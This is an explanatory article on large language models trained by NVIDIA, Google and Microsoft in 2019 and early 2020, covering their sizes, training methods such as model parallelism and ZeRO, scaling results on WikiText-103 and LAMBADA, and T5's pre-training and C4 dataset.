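# Large language models from Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft in 2019 and early 2020, and what they showed about scaling

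## Which large language models did Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft train before GPT-3?

Between August 2019 and February 2020, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft published four language models that were unusually large for their time. NVIDIA trained Megatron-LM, with 8.3 billion parameters. Google trained T5, with 11 billion, and a chatbot named Meena, with 2.6 billion. Microsoft trained Turing-NLG, with 17 billion. In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and influenced many later models.

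### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, in which a common word is usually one token and a rare word several. For each position in a text the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole text:

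p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The same machinery can write. A program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in the neural network, most of which are entries in large matrices. The parameters start out random. During training, a computer runs the network on real text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size.

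Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. The penalty for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the loss is the average penalty over all tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/4 would have the same perplexity, so a perplexity of 4 is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely options. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. Any fall of 0.69 in the loss halves the perplexity.

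Perplexities are comparable only on the same text and in the same unit. In the paper *MegatronLM*, NVIDIA's researchers tested their model on WikiText-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. The test portion has 245,566 words, which became 270,329 tokens. They divided the total penalty by the number of words, as earlier researchers had. On that text, a perplexity of 10 per token is equivalent to about 12.6 per word. Google measured Meena's perplexity per token on social-media conversations, with a vocabulary of only about 8,000 tokens, so it cannot be ranked against NVIDIA's.

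### Pre-training, fine-tuning and prompting

In 2019 most researchers used language models in two stages. In *BERT*, the Google paper that did most to spread the method, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained a network on unlabelled text (pre-training), then continued training all its parameters on labelled examples of one task, such as questions paired with answers (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning took much less computation than pre-training. Starting from a pre-trained model, anyone could reproduce each of the paper's results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a unit of Google's own AI processors. But each task needed its own labelled data and its own copy of the model.

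OpenAI's researchers were more interested in skipping the second stage, fine-tuning. A pre-trained model can attempt a task if it is written as text to continue, such as a passage, a question about it and a blank for the answer. In zero-shot testing, the model gets no examples and no further training. In few-shot testing, the input also includes some worked examples, but the model's parameters stay fixed. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave the model 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into its 2,048-token input. They wrote that fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

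### Three layouts of the transformer

All the models here are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Their main component is self-attention, which replaces each token's vector of numbers with a weighted average of the vectors for other tokens. If the input vectors are x₁, x₂, …, the output at position i is yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ, where the network computes the weights wᵢⱼ from the text. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020) explain in the T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, that transformer layouts differ in which weights the designers force to zero.

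A decoder-only model, such as GPT-2, sets wᵢⱼ to zero whenever j is greater than i, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, as next-token prediction requires. With the usual proportions, such a model has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, where the width is the length of each token's vector. This formula gives 17.0 billion parameters for Turing-NLG, which has 78 layers and a width of 4,256, and 174 billion for GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288.

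An encoder-only model, such as BERT, doesn't restrict the attention weights, so each position can use the text on both its left and its right. Next-token prediction would be trivial for such a network, because the next token is already in its input. Devlin and colleagues instead selected 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a blank, and trained the network to restore the originals. The trained model is suited to classifying a text or marking the answer in a passage, but not to writing.

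In an encoder-decoder model such as T5, the encoder processes the whole input, with each token able to attend to every other, and the decoder produces the output one token at a time, using the encoder's result and its own output so far. Google's team pre-trained T5 by deleting short stretches of text, 15% of the tokens in all, and having the decoder supply them. Raffel and colleagues compared layouts in small models that they then fine-tuned, and the encoder-decoder did best on every group of tasks, so in 2019 GPT-2's decoder-only design was not the obvious choice for someone who planned to fine-tune.

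### The cost of training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule that training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a January 2020 OpenAI paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. In the forward pass, the network processes each token with one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. The backward pass calculates how a small change in each parameter would have changed the loss. It takes about twice as many operations, because at each matrix the computer must work out the effect of both the matrix's entries and the numbers that went into it. That adds 4 operations, for a total of 6. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about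 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about a week on a machine that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Kaplan and colleagues left out the lookup tables that turn tokens into vectors and the part of self-attention whose compute grows with the length of the input. The second omission is small for wide models, and by their formula it is under 2% for GPT-3. "Tokens" here means all tokens processed, including repeats. Meena's training set had 61 billion tokens, and Google went through it 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion.

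The rule needs a correction for T5 because it is an encoder-decoder model. The input passes only through the encoder and the output only through the decoder, so about half the parameters process each token. Raffel and colleagues found that such a model takes about as much compute to run as a decoder-only model with half as many parameters. T5 has 11 billion parameters, but its compute per token is therefore closer to that of a model built like GPT-2 with 5 or 6 billion.

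### From BERT and GPT-2 to GPT-3

BERT and GPT-2 were the reference points for the models that followed. Google published BERT in October 2018. Its larger version, BERT-large, has 340 million parameters, and Google trained it on books (800 million words) and the English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on WebText, 40 GB of text from 8 million web pages linked in Reddit posts that had some approval from other users. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 in four sizes, the second smallest as large as BERT-large, and zero-shot results generally improved with size. GPT-2 was still far behind specialized systems on question answering, summarization and translation. OpenAI's researchers expected more compute and data to help, and noted that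 others had published similar hypotheses.

NVIDIA was the first of the three companies to go well past GPT-2. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia claims new breakthroughs in real-time conversational AI* (2019) reported the announcement on 13 August of a model that NVIDIA said was 24 times the size of BERT and 5.6 times the size of GPT-2. In September, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) described the work in *Megatron-LM* as providing tools for the next step in the growth of language models. The obstacle was memory, since one of NVIDIA's 32 GB processors could hold only about 1.2 billion parameters along with the other numbers needed for training. The paper also covers a model similar to BERT with 3.9 billion parameters.

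T5 followed in October 2019. Raffel and colleagues presented their paper as a survey of existing methods and wrote that they did not aim to propose new ones. At the end, they combined the best choices from their comparisons and scaled up to an 11-billion-parameter model.

Google trained Meena for a narrower purpose, conversation. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked whether making a single network bigger would be enough for it to converse well on any subject, or whether it also needed hand-designed components around it. Meena has 1 encoder block and 13 decoder blocks, all of a modified kind found by an automated search. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) mentioned foreign-language practice as one possible use in their Google blog post, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*.

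Microsoft's aims were the most commercial of the four. In *Turing-NLG*, the February 2020 blog post that introduced the model, Microsoft described using it to summarize emails and documents, help Office users write, and answer questions in digital assistants. The company also argued that training one large model and sharing it across many tasks is more efficient than training a new model for each. Microsoft built on NVIDIA's software and copied its training settings so that the two companies' results would be comparable. VentureBeat reported on the day of the release that Microsoft, like Google with Meena, was limiting the model to private demonstrations.

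| Model and maker | Published | Parameters | Layout | Training text | Stated purpose | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (NVIDIA) | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | Decoder-only | 174 GB: Wikipedia, news, stories and web pages linked from Reddit | Tools for training larger models | Shoeybi and colleagues |
| T5-11B (Google) | October 2019 | 11 billion | Encoder-decoder | C4, about 750 GB of cleaned English web pages, plus labelled tasks | Compare existing methods, then find their limits at scale | Raffel and colleagues |
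| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | Encoder-decoder, mostly decoder | 341 GB of public social-media conversations | A chatbot for any subject | Adiwardana and colleagues |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | February 2020 | 17 billion | Decoder-only | The same type of text as Megatron-LM | Summaries, answers and writing help in Microsoft products | Microsoft |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | Decoder-only | Filtered web pages (60% of the mix), pages linked from Reddit, books, Wikipedia | Test whether few-shot learning improves with size | Brown and colleagues |

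### Two questions

Brown and colleagues cited Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG as steps in a trend, and wrote that each increase in size had brought better text or better results on tasks. It is less obvious how much the four earlier models added to the case for scaling, which is that larger models keep getting better if they have enough data and compute. The quantitative case rests on scaling laws, formulas that predict loss from model size, data or training compute and are fitted to experimental results. Kaplan and colleagues published a set of them in January 2020.

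The four models can't be placed on a single scaling curve because their makers used different architectures, training data and measures of performance. NVIDIA and Microsoft reported perplexity on WikiText-103 and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage when people need the whole passage to guess it. T5's best-known result is its fine-tuned score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks with a reported human score of 89.8. For Meena, Google had people judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, then averaged the two percentages to get the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA).

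The other question is why none of the three companies trained a dense model of about 175 billion parameters before OpenAI did. GPT-3 is about ten times the size of Turing-NLG, which Microsoft had published three months earlier, and Brown and colleagues described their method as a fairly direct enlargement of the one used for GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's processors, in a computing cluster that Microsoft provided. Google had its own processors and had invented the transformer.

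A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse model, such as a mixture of experts, uses only a small part of them for each. A sparse model can therefore have very many parameters but need only a modest amount of computation per token. Brown and colleagues claimed the size record only among "non-sparse" language models.

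## What did NVIDIA's and Microsoft's models show about size and prediction?

NVIDIA's Megatron-LM models have 355 million, 2.5 billion and 8.3 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG has 17 billion. Microsoft followed NVIDIA's set-up closely, so size is the main difference between the four models, though not the only one. Scores on WikiText-103 and LAMBADA improved with each increase in size, but by less each time.

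Neither of the two largest models would have fitted on one processor, so both companies first had to solve a memory problem.

### Splitting a layer across GPUs

Both companies trained on V100 GPUs, NVIDIA processors with 32 GB of memory each. The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism, in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, the set of texts for one training step. For every parameter, the GPU computes a gradient, a number that gives the direction and size of the change that would lower the loss. The GPUs then average their gradients, so every copy makes the same update. Data parallelism makes training faster, but it doesn't help with a model that is too big for one GPU.

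Shoeybi and colleagues therefore split the layers themselves. Besides self-attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward block, in which two large matrices, A and B, transform each token's vector. If X is a matrix with one row per token, the block computes

Y = GeLU(XA)

Z = YB

GeLU is a function that acts on each number separately. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Two GPUs can share the work like this:

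1. Each GPU gets all of X.
2. GPU 1 holds the left half of A's columns, A₁, and GPU 2 holds the right half, A₂. They compute Y₁ = GeLU(XA₁) and Y₂ = GeLU(XA₂), which are the left and right halves of Y.
3. GPU 1 holds the top half of B's rows, B₁, and GPU 2 holds the bottom half, B₂. They compute Y₁B₁ and Y₂B₂.
4. The GPUs add the two products, because Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂, and each keeps a copy of the sum. An exchange in which every GPU contributes numbers and every GPU gets the total is an all-reduce.

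The GPUs exchange nothing until the last step. If they split A by rows instead, each would have only part of the sum for each entry of XA. They would need an extra exchange to add the parts before applying GeLU, because GeLU of a sum is not the sum of the GeLUs. A simpler function that replaces negative numbers with zero has the same property. If the two partial sums are 3 and −2, adding first gives 1, but applying the function first gives 3.

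Self-attention is even easier to divide. The block has several heads, each of which computes its own attention weights, so each GPU can take some of the heads. The matrix that combines their results is split by rows, like B, and a second all-reduce adds up the products. Each block also needs one all-reduce in the backward pass, because every GPU used the same X and the effects of a change in X must be summed across the GPUs. A layer therefore needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Shoeybi and colleagues added them to existing PyTorch code with a few lines, while earlier systems for splitting models had required researchers to rewrite the model.

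NVIDIA split each copy of the 8.3-billion-parameter model across 8 GPUs and ran 64 copies in parallel, using 512 GPUs in all. Each copy handled 8 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, and each token's vector has 3,072 numbers, so every all-reduce inside a layer covered about 25 million numbers. The 72 layers required at least 288 of these all-reduces per step. Sharing the network's output scores would have meant a much larger exchange, because the model computes a score at each position for every entry in the vocabulary. NVIDIA had padded the vocabulary to 51,200 entries so that it divided evenly, which makes about 420 million scores per copy. Instead of sending them all to every GPU, NVIDIA had each GPU compute its own part of the loss, which reduced the exchange to roughly one number per token.

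Because this much traffic needs fast connections, NVIDIA kept each copy of the model inside one 16-GPU server, where data could move at 300 GB a second, compared with 100 GB a second between servers. A single GPU training a 1.2-billion-parameter model sustained 39 trillion operations a second, 30% of its theoretical peak. All 512 GPUs together reached 15.1 quadrillion operations a second on the 8.3-billion-parameter model, 76% of what they would have reached if each had matched the single GPU's speed.

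### How ZeRO made room for 17 billion parameters

A model with 17 billion parameters is near the limit of this method. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) estimated in *ZeRO* that Megatron's code could train models of up to 16 to 20 billion parameters at an acceptable speed, the most that fits in one 16-GPU server. When these Microsoft researchers split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, each GPU performed only about 5 trillion operations a second, less than 5% of its peak.

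Their way round the limit starts from an account of where the memory goes. The parameters themselves take up little of it. In the usual set-up of the time, each parameter needed:

- 2 bytes for the parameter, as a 16-bit number
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 12 bytes for Adam, the method that turns gradients into updates. Adam keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter and two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square.

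Training takes at least 16 bytes of memory per parameter. GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters take up 3 GB, but training the model takes at least 24 GB, not counting the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. For 17 billion parameters, the same calculation gives 272 GB.

Ordinary data parallelism stores all 16 bytes again in every copy of the model. ZeRO, short for Zero Redundancy Optimizer, removes most of this duplication. When GPUs average their gradients, the all-reduce normally has two halves. In the first half, each GPU receives the finished total for its own portion of the parameters. In the second, the GPUs pass these totals around until each has the full set. ZeRO moves the update to the point between the halves. Each GPU receives the total gradients for its portion, updates those parameters using Adam's numbers, which only it stores, and then sends out the new parameters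 instead of the gradients. The amount of traffic stays the same. With N copies of the model, the memory per parameter falls from 16 bytes to

2 + 14/N bytes

Splitting Turing-NLG across 4 GPUs leaves each GPU with 4.25 billion parameters. Without ZeRO, these would need 68 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, far more than a V100 has. 256 GPUs can hold 64 copies of the model, so N is 64 and ZeRO needs only 2.2 bytes per parameter, or about 9.4 GB per GPU. Splitting the model across 16 GPUs without ZeRO would take 17 GB per GPU. Microsoft could therefore go from a 16-way to a 4-way split and still use less memory on each GPU.

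A 4-way split also reduces traffic between GPUs and lets each one multiply larger matrices, which is more efficient. According to Microsoft, each server could process four times as many sequences at once, and training took a third of the time. With batches of 512 sequences, the new software needed 256 GPUs, while Megatron's code alone needed 1,024. Microsoft released the new software as part of DeepSpeed, a free library for training large models.

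ZeRO can also divide the parameters themselves among the copies, which increases traffic by 50%. Microsoft did not use this option for Turing-NLG. By May 2020, Rajbhandari and colleagues had run models of up to 170 billion parameters on 400 GPUs without it, though only in short speed tests. They calculated that a trillion parameters would fit in the memory of 1,024 GPUs, but that training such a model would take over a year, so computing power had become a tighter limit than memory.

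It isn't clear how much hardware Turing-NLG itself took. In slides from March 2020, Shoeybi and colleagues listed 400 GPUs, not 256, for 60 days. Rajbhandari and colleagues gave a sustained speed of 41.4 trillion operations a second per GPU, and at that speed 400 GPUs would have finished in about 15 days. Either the run was slower or idle for much of the time, or the 60 days cover the whole project.

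### Scores from 355 million to 17 billion parameters

Shoeybi and colleagues kept near-duplicates, the Wikipedia articles that appear in the WikiText-103 test and a collection of books that overlaps with LAMBADA out of their 174 GB of training text. Each model trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 157 billion tokens in total. One pass over the data took 68,507 steps, so each model went through it about 4.4 times. Each pass took about two days for the 8.3-billion-parameter model. Microsoft used batches of the same size and the same number of steps for Turing-NLG, announced on 10 February 2020. By the rule of thumb of 6 operations per parameter per token, training took about 8 × 10²¹ operations for the 8.3-billion-parameter model and about 1.6 × 10²² for Turing-NLG.

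| Parameters | Maker | Layers | Width | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | NVIDIA | 24 | 1,024 | 19.31 | 45.18% |
| 2.5 billion | NVIDIA | 54 | 1,920 | 12.76 | 61.73% |
| 8.3 billion | NVIDIA | 72 | 3,072 | 10.81 | 66.51% |
| 17 billion | Microsoft | 78 | 4,256 | 10.21 | 67.98% |

Rajbhandari and colleagues confirm Turing-NLG's perplexity of 10.21, although they misname the test "Webtext-103". The LAMBADA score is the one usually quoted from Microsoft's announcement. NVIDIA's slides give slightly different numbers for its two smaller models, such as a perplexity of 12.68 instead of 12.76, but the differences don't matter here.

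All of these scores are zero-shot. That makes the WikiText-103 results more impressive, because the previous best perplexity, 15.79, came from a system trained on that dataset's own training articles. On LAMBADA, the previous best was GPT-2's 63.24%, which OpenAI reached using a filter that ruled out very common words as answers. Microsoft pointed out that neither Megatron-LM nor Turing-NLG used such a filter. NVIDIA also counted an answer as correct only if the model predicted every token of the last word. So the 2.5-billion-parameter model's lower score of 61.73% was not a step back from GPT-2.

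Web text used to train a model may contain parts of a test. NVIDIA's researchers counted how many of the eight-word sequences in each test also occurred in their training text. The overlap was at most 10.8% for WikiText-103 and 1.4% for LAMBADA. The WikiText-103 figure is close to the 9.1% overlap between that dataset's own training and test articles. Overlap could have improved the results a little, but it can't explain why perplexity fell from 19 to 11 across NVIDIA's three models, since all three trained on the same text.

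The loss on text held back from the training data followed the same order, with larger models ahead both after the same number of steps and at the end of training. The 8.3-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 9.27, and NVIDIA noted that its perplexity was still falling when training stopped. Turing-NLG reached a lower perplexity partway through its training.

Microsoft also tested Turing-NLG on tasks closer to its products. One was answering a question about a passage in a full sentence, whereas search engines of the time would highlight a name. Microsoft had at most 100,000 training examples for this task. After fine-tuning on only a few thousand of them, Turing-NLG beat the company's previous system, which had been trained on the whole set several times. People judged whether the answers were factually and grammatically correct, because the standard automatic score only measures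 word overlap with a reference answer. For summarization, Microsoft fine-tuned the model on about 4 million examples from nearly all the public datasets and compared it with PEGASUS, another recent transformer.

Microsoft concluded from the question-answering test that a larger pre-trained model needs fewer examples to learn a task. That may be right, but the test doesn't show it, because the older system was an LSTM, a different type of network, so size, architecture and pre-training all changed at once. A fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter Megatron model would have been a better comparison. The sample summaries were fluent but uneven. One summary, of a Microsoft blog post about carbon emissions, included the announcement of the same climate fund twice.

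### Were the gains running out?

Perplexity fell by 6.55 from the first model to the second, then by 1.95, and then by only 0.60. The steps also got smaller, though. The second model is 7 times the size of the first, and Turing-NLG is only twice the size of the largest Megatron model. To compare the steps fairly, suppose that the loss is proportional to a power of the number of parameters:

loss ∝ size^(−a)

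The exponent a measures how quickly the loss falls as models grow. Two models are enough to estimate it. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, which gives 2.961 for the 355-million-parameter model and 2.546 for the 2.5-billion-parameter one. Then

a = ln(2.961 / 2.546) / ln(2.5 / 0.355) = 0.151 / 1.952 ≈ 0.077

The same calculation gives about 0.056 from 2.5 to 8.3 billion parameters and 0.034 from 8.3 to 17 billion. Doubling the size therefore cut the loss by about 5% at the beginning of the series, 4% in the middle and 2% at the end. The decline in LAMBADA errors slowed similarly.

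A power law with a small exponent implies diminishing returns even if the exponent stays constant. With an exponent of 0.077, halving the loss would take a model about 8,000 times as large. If the exponent fell as models grew, each doubling in size would also reduce the loss by a smaller percentage than the last. OpenAI's scaling laws of January 2020 have a constant exponent of 0.076 for model size when data is not the limit. The first step of the NVIDIA series has almost exactly that exponent, and the later steps have smaller ones.

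A difference in units doesn't explain this. NVIDIA calculated perplexity per word and OpenAI measured loss per token, but the exponent is the same either way. The WikiText-103 test set has 1.10 tokens per word, so every model's loss per word is 1.10 times its loss per token, and the factor cancels when one loss is divided by another. The unit would matter only if Microsoft had used a different one from NVIDIA. But if Turing-NLG's perplexity of 10.21 were per token, it would be equivalent to 12.9 per word, which would make Turing-NLG worse than a model it had beaten on held-out text.

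A floor on the loss is a better explanation. No model can predict text perfectly, since people often could have chosen a different word. If part of the loss can never go away, a more natural formula is

loss = floor + c × size^(−b)

where c is a constant. NVIDIA's three models fit this exactly with b = 0.27 and a floor of 1.94, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. The part of the loss above the floor then shrinks by a steady 17% with every doubling, but the simple exponent a still drifts downward, because the floor makes up more and more of what is left. Extending the curve to 17 billion parameters gives a perplexity of 10.0 and an exponent of 0.045 for the last step. That would account for about half of the final drop in the exponent, from 0.056 to 0.034. The floor itself is little more than a guess, however. With three unknowns and three models, some curve of this kind was almost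 bound to fit.

All four models also trained on the same number of tokens, 157 billion. That was about 440 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, 19 for the 8.3-billion-parameter model and 9 for Turing-NLG. The larger models were probably further from the best loss they could have reached, as the 8.3-billion-parameter model's still-falling perplexity suggests. More text might have helped them more than it would have helped the smallest. Every model also went through its training documents more than once, and repetition handicaps a large model more because it can memorize more of the text.

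Turing-NLG had a further handicap of its own. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. It usually starts high and comes down towards the end, which lets the loss settle. Both companies used a cosine schedule, in which the rate after t steps is roughly

rate = peak × ½ × (1 + cos(πt / T))

Here T is the number of steps over which the learning rate is meant to fall. NVIDIA set T to 300,000, the length of its run, and the rate fell from a peak of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to a minimum of 1 × 10⁻⁵. Microsoft wrote that it had used the same learning schedule, but it set T to 500,000 and stopped after 300,000 steps. The formula gives Turing-NLG a final rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a third of its peak and five times NVIDIA's final rate, so the model's loss had probably not finished falling.

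Turing-NLG would have needed only a slightly lower perplexity, 9.84 instead of 10.21, to keep the exponent at 0.056. Letting the learning rate fall all the way might have closed some or all of that gap, but Microsoft did not report such a run.

Each of these exponents rests on only two training runs, so they may not be steady. A second NVIDIA series gives some idea of how much they vary. In the March 2020 slides, Shoeybi and colleagues listed five chatbot models trained on Reddit conversations. Perplexity fell from 23.14 for 117 million parameters to 18.92 for 355 million, 17.18 for 774 million, 16.08 for 1.2 billion and 13.24 for 8.3 billion. The exponents between neighbouring sizes are 0.060, 0.043, 0.054 and 0.038. They tend downward, as in the main series, but the third is 0.011 higher than the second. The last drop in the main series, 0.022, is only twice as large as that rise.

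The four models are good evidence that larger models predict text better, at least up to 17 billion parameters, but poor evidence about how long that would continue. GPT-3 scored 76% on LAMBADA in May 2020, zero-shot. Three months earlier, the zero-shot LAMBADA results alone could reasonably have suggested that progress was stalling, because doubling the parameters had added only 1.5 percentage points.

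### The run that overfitted

The 8.3-billion-parameter model with a perplexity of 10.81 was NVIDIA's second attempt. Its first, announced in August 2019, had trained on only 37 GB of text from web pages linked on Reddit. NVIDIA's announcement reported that this model began to overfit after about six passes over the data. Overfitting means that a model gets better at predicting its training text but worse at predicting new text, because it is increasingly memorizing the training text. The researchers stopped the run early for this reason, according to the caption of NVIDIA's original chart, which is reproduced in *Megatron Unleashed* (2019), a blog post by the computer vendor Exxact.

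NVIDIA had also trained smaller models on the same text, down to 345 million parameters, but it reported overfitting only in the largest, which had 8.3 billion. If that text had the same ratio of bytes to tokens as NVIDIA's later dataset, its 37 GB held about 7.6 billion tokens, or less than one per parameter. NVIDIA suggested using larger datasets, and by early September it had retrained the model on the 174 GB collection, which has more than four tokens per parameter. This time, perplexity on held-out text kept falling until training ended.

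The change lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 17.41 for the August model to 10.81 for the retrained one. That is an improvement in loss of 0.48, more than the 0.41 gained by going from 355 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The 355-million-parameter model trained on the new text was not much worse than the August model, which was 23 times its size.

Some of this was not due to the amount of data. According to Exxact, NVIDIA had removed Wikipedia content from the 37 GB dataset, while the new one included Wikipedia except for the test articles. The retrained model had therefore trained on the kind of text in WikiText-103. Still, a company that had tried 8.3 billion parameters only on the smaller dataset would have had reason to think that making models larger no longer helped.

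### A larger BERT that got worse

In September 2019, Lan, Chen and colleagues, most of them at Google, ran into what looked like such a limit. In *ALBERT* (2019), they asked whether making language models larger was enough to make them better. They doubled the width of BERT-large from 1,024 to 2,048, which raised the number of parameters from 334 million to 1.27 billion, and called the result BERT-xlarge. They tested both models on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions from English exams for Chinese middle and high schools. BERT-large got 73.9% right, and BERT-xlarge only 54.3%.

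In a second comparison in the same paper, BERT-xlarge did even worse on RACE, scoring 39.7%, where guessing would get about 25%. It also scored lower than BERT-base, which has 108 million parameters, on all five tasks. NVIDIA's problem in August had been overfitting, but Lan and colleagues saw no obvious sign of that here. An overfitted model does well on its training text, whereas BERT-xlarge was also worse at filling in the blanks during training. Lan and colleagues concluded that the larger model was harder to train.

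Their solution was ALBERT, in which all the layers share one set of parameters. The largest version got 82.3% on RACE with only 233 million parameters, fewer than BERT-large, but it was still a larger model when measured by computation. It has 12 layers with a width of 4,096, and it has to do the multiplications for every layer, even though the matrices are the same each time. An ordinary model of that shape would have about 2.4 billion parameters. Lan and colleagues acknowledged that this version took more computation than BERT-large, which trained about three times as fast.

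NVIDIA's researchers found a way to enlarge BERT without sharing parameters. It concerns layer normalization, an operation that rescales each token's vector so that its numbers have a standard average and spread. Each block in a transformer adds its result to its input, an arrangement known as a residual connection. If x is the input and F is the block, the original BERT computes

LayerNorm(x + F(x))

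and the version that Shoeybi and colleagues adopted computes

x + F(LayerNorm(x))

In the original order, everything that passes between layers goes through a normalization, including the gradients on their way back. This can make training a deep network unstable. In the new order, x also has a direct path from the first layer to the last, and the normalization affects only what enters each block. GPT-2 already used this order, which may be why NVIDIA had no such trouble with its decoder-only models.

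To test the change, Shoeybi and colleagues trained BERT models with 336 million and 752 million parameters. The original order worked well at the smaller size but was unstable at the larger one. With the new order, the larger model trained steadily and reached a lower loss. They then trained three sizes with the new order, the second of which has the same shape as BERT-xlarge:

| Parameters | Perplexity on held-out text | RACE | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI |
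|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 million | 1.58 | 83.0% | 88.1 | 89.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.30 | 87.3% | 90.2 | 90.9% |
| 3.9 billion | 1.16 | 89.5% | 91.2 | 91.4% |

SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a passage, or recognize that there is none. MNLI tests whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another. The perplexities are very low because BERT sees the text on both sides of each blank, so they can't be compared with those of the decoder-only models.

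The 1.3-billion-parameter design scored 54.3% on RACE when Lan and colleagues trained it and 87.3% when NVIDIA did, but layer normalization was not the only difference. NVIDIA trained on more than ten times as much text, and its model processed about four times as many sequences. Lan and colleagues also used one learning rate for all their models, which may have been too high for the largest. NVIDIA's experiment with 752 million parameters is better evidence of what layer normalization did, because NVIDIA changed only the order of operations.

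According to the March 2020 slides, the 3.9-billion-parameter BERT took 25 days to train on 512 GPUs, compared with 10 days for the 8.3-billion-parameter decoder-only model. The BERT model's scores in the table were taken after 1.5 million steps, before its run had finished, while the two smaller models had completed 2 million steps.

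## What did Google's T5 experiments say about making models bigger?

Google's T5 team fine-tuned its models and tested them on tasks such as answering questions, summarizing news and translating, whereas NVIDIA and Microsoft mostly measured how well their models predicted text. Larger T5 models scored better on most tasks, and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, came within a point of the human score on SuperGLUE. But translation into Romanian hardly improved with size, and some of the gains came from changes in the training method.

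### Text in, text out

Raffel and colleagues put every task into the same form, in which the model reads text and writes text. For a translation, the input was "translate English to German: That is good." and the target was "Das ist gut." In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the input contained both sentences and the target was a single word, such as "entailment". For a task that involved rating the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5, the researchers rounded the scores to the nearest 0.2 and trained the model to write them as text, such as "2.6". This format let them use one network and one loss function for everything, including pre-training.

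T5 was pre-trained to fill in blanks in text, a method known as span corruption. The paper's example starts from the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week."

1. A program picks some tokens at random, here "for", "inviting" and "last".
2. It replaces each unbroken run of picked tokens with one numbered blank. The input becomes: Thank you BLANK-1 me to your party BLANK-2 week.
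3. The target lists what is missing: BLANK-1 for inviting BLANK-2 last END.
4. The decoder predicts each token of the target with the correct earlier tokens in view.

Short targets save computation. If the program removes 75 of 500 tokens in 25 runs, the input has 450 tokens and the target has 101, while BERT's original exercise, adapted to this format, would have the decoder write out all 500. Filling in blanks also led to better fine-tuned results than predicting the continuation of a text, with a SuperGLUE score of 71.36 against 64.29 for the same encoder-decoder network. Variations on the blanks mattered much less. For example, removing runs of three tokens on average raised the score to 72.53.

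### C4 and the trillion-token run

The training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive that yields about 20 TB of text from web pages every month. Most of that text is useless for training, such as menus, error messages and duplicates. Raffel and colleagues took the archive for April 2019 and kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and had at least three words. They removed pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with any word from a list of obscenities, and pages with a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. They also removed repeated passages and pages that a language detector did not classify as English with at least 99% probability. The result, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), is about 750 GB. A version without most of these filters was 6.1 TB, but a model trained on it did worse on every task, scoring 68.04 on SuperGLUE instead of 71.36.

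Smaller collections sometimes did better than C4. Training on just 20 GB of Wikipedia and books gave a SuperGLUE score of 73.24. Almost all of the gain over C4 came from a single reading test whose passages are largely from fiction.

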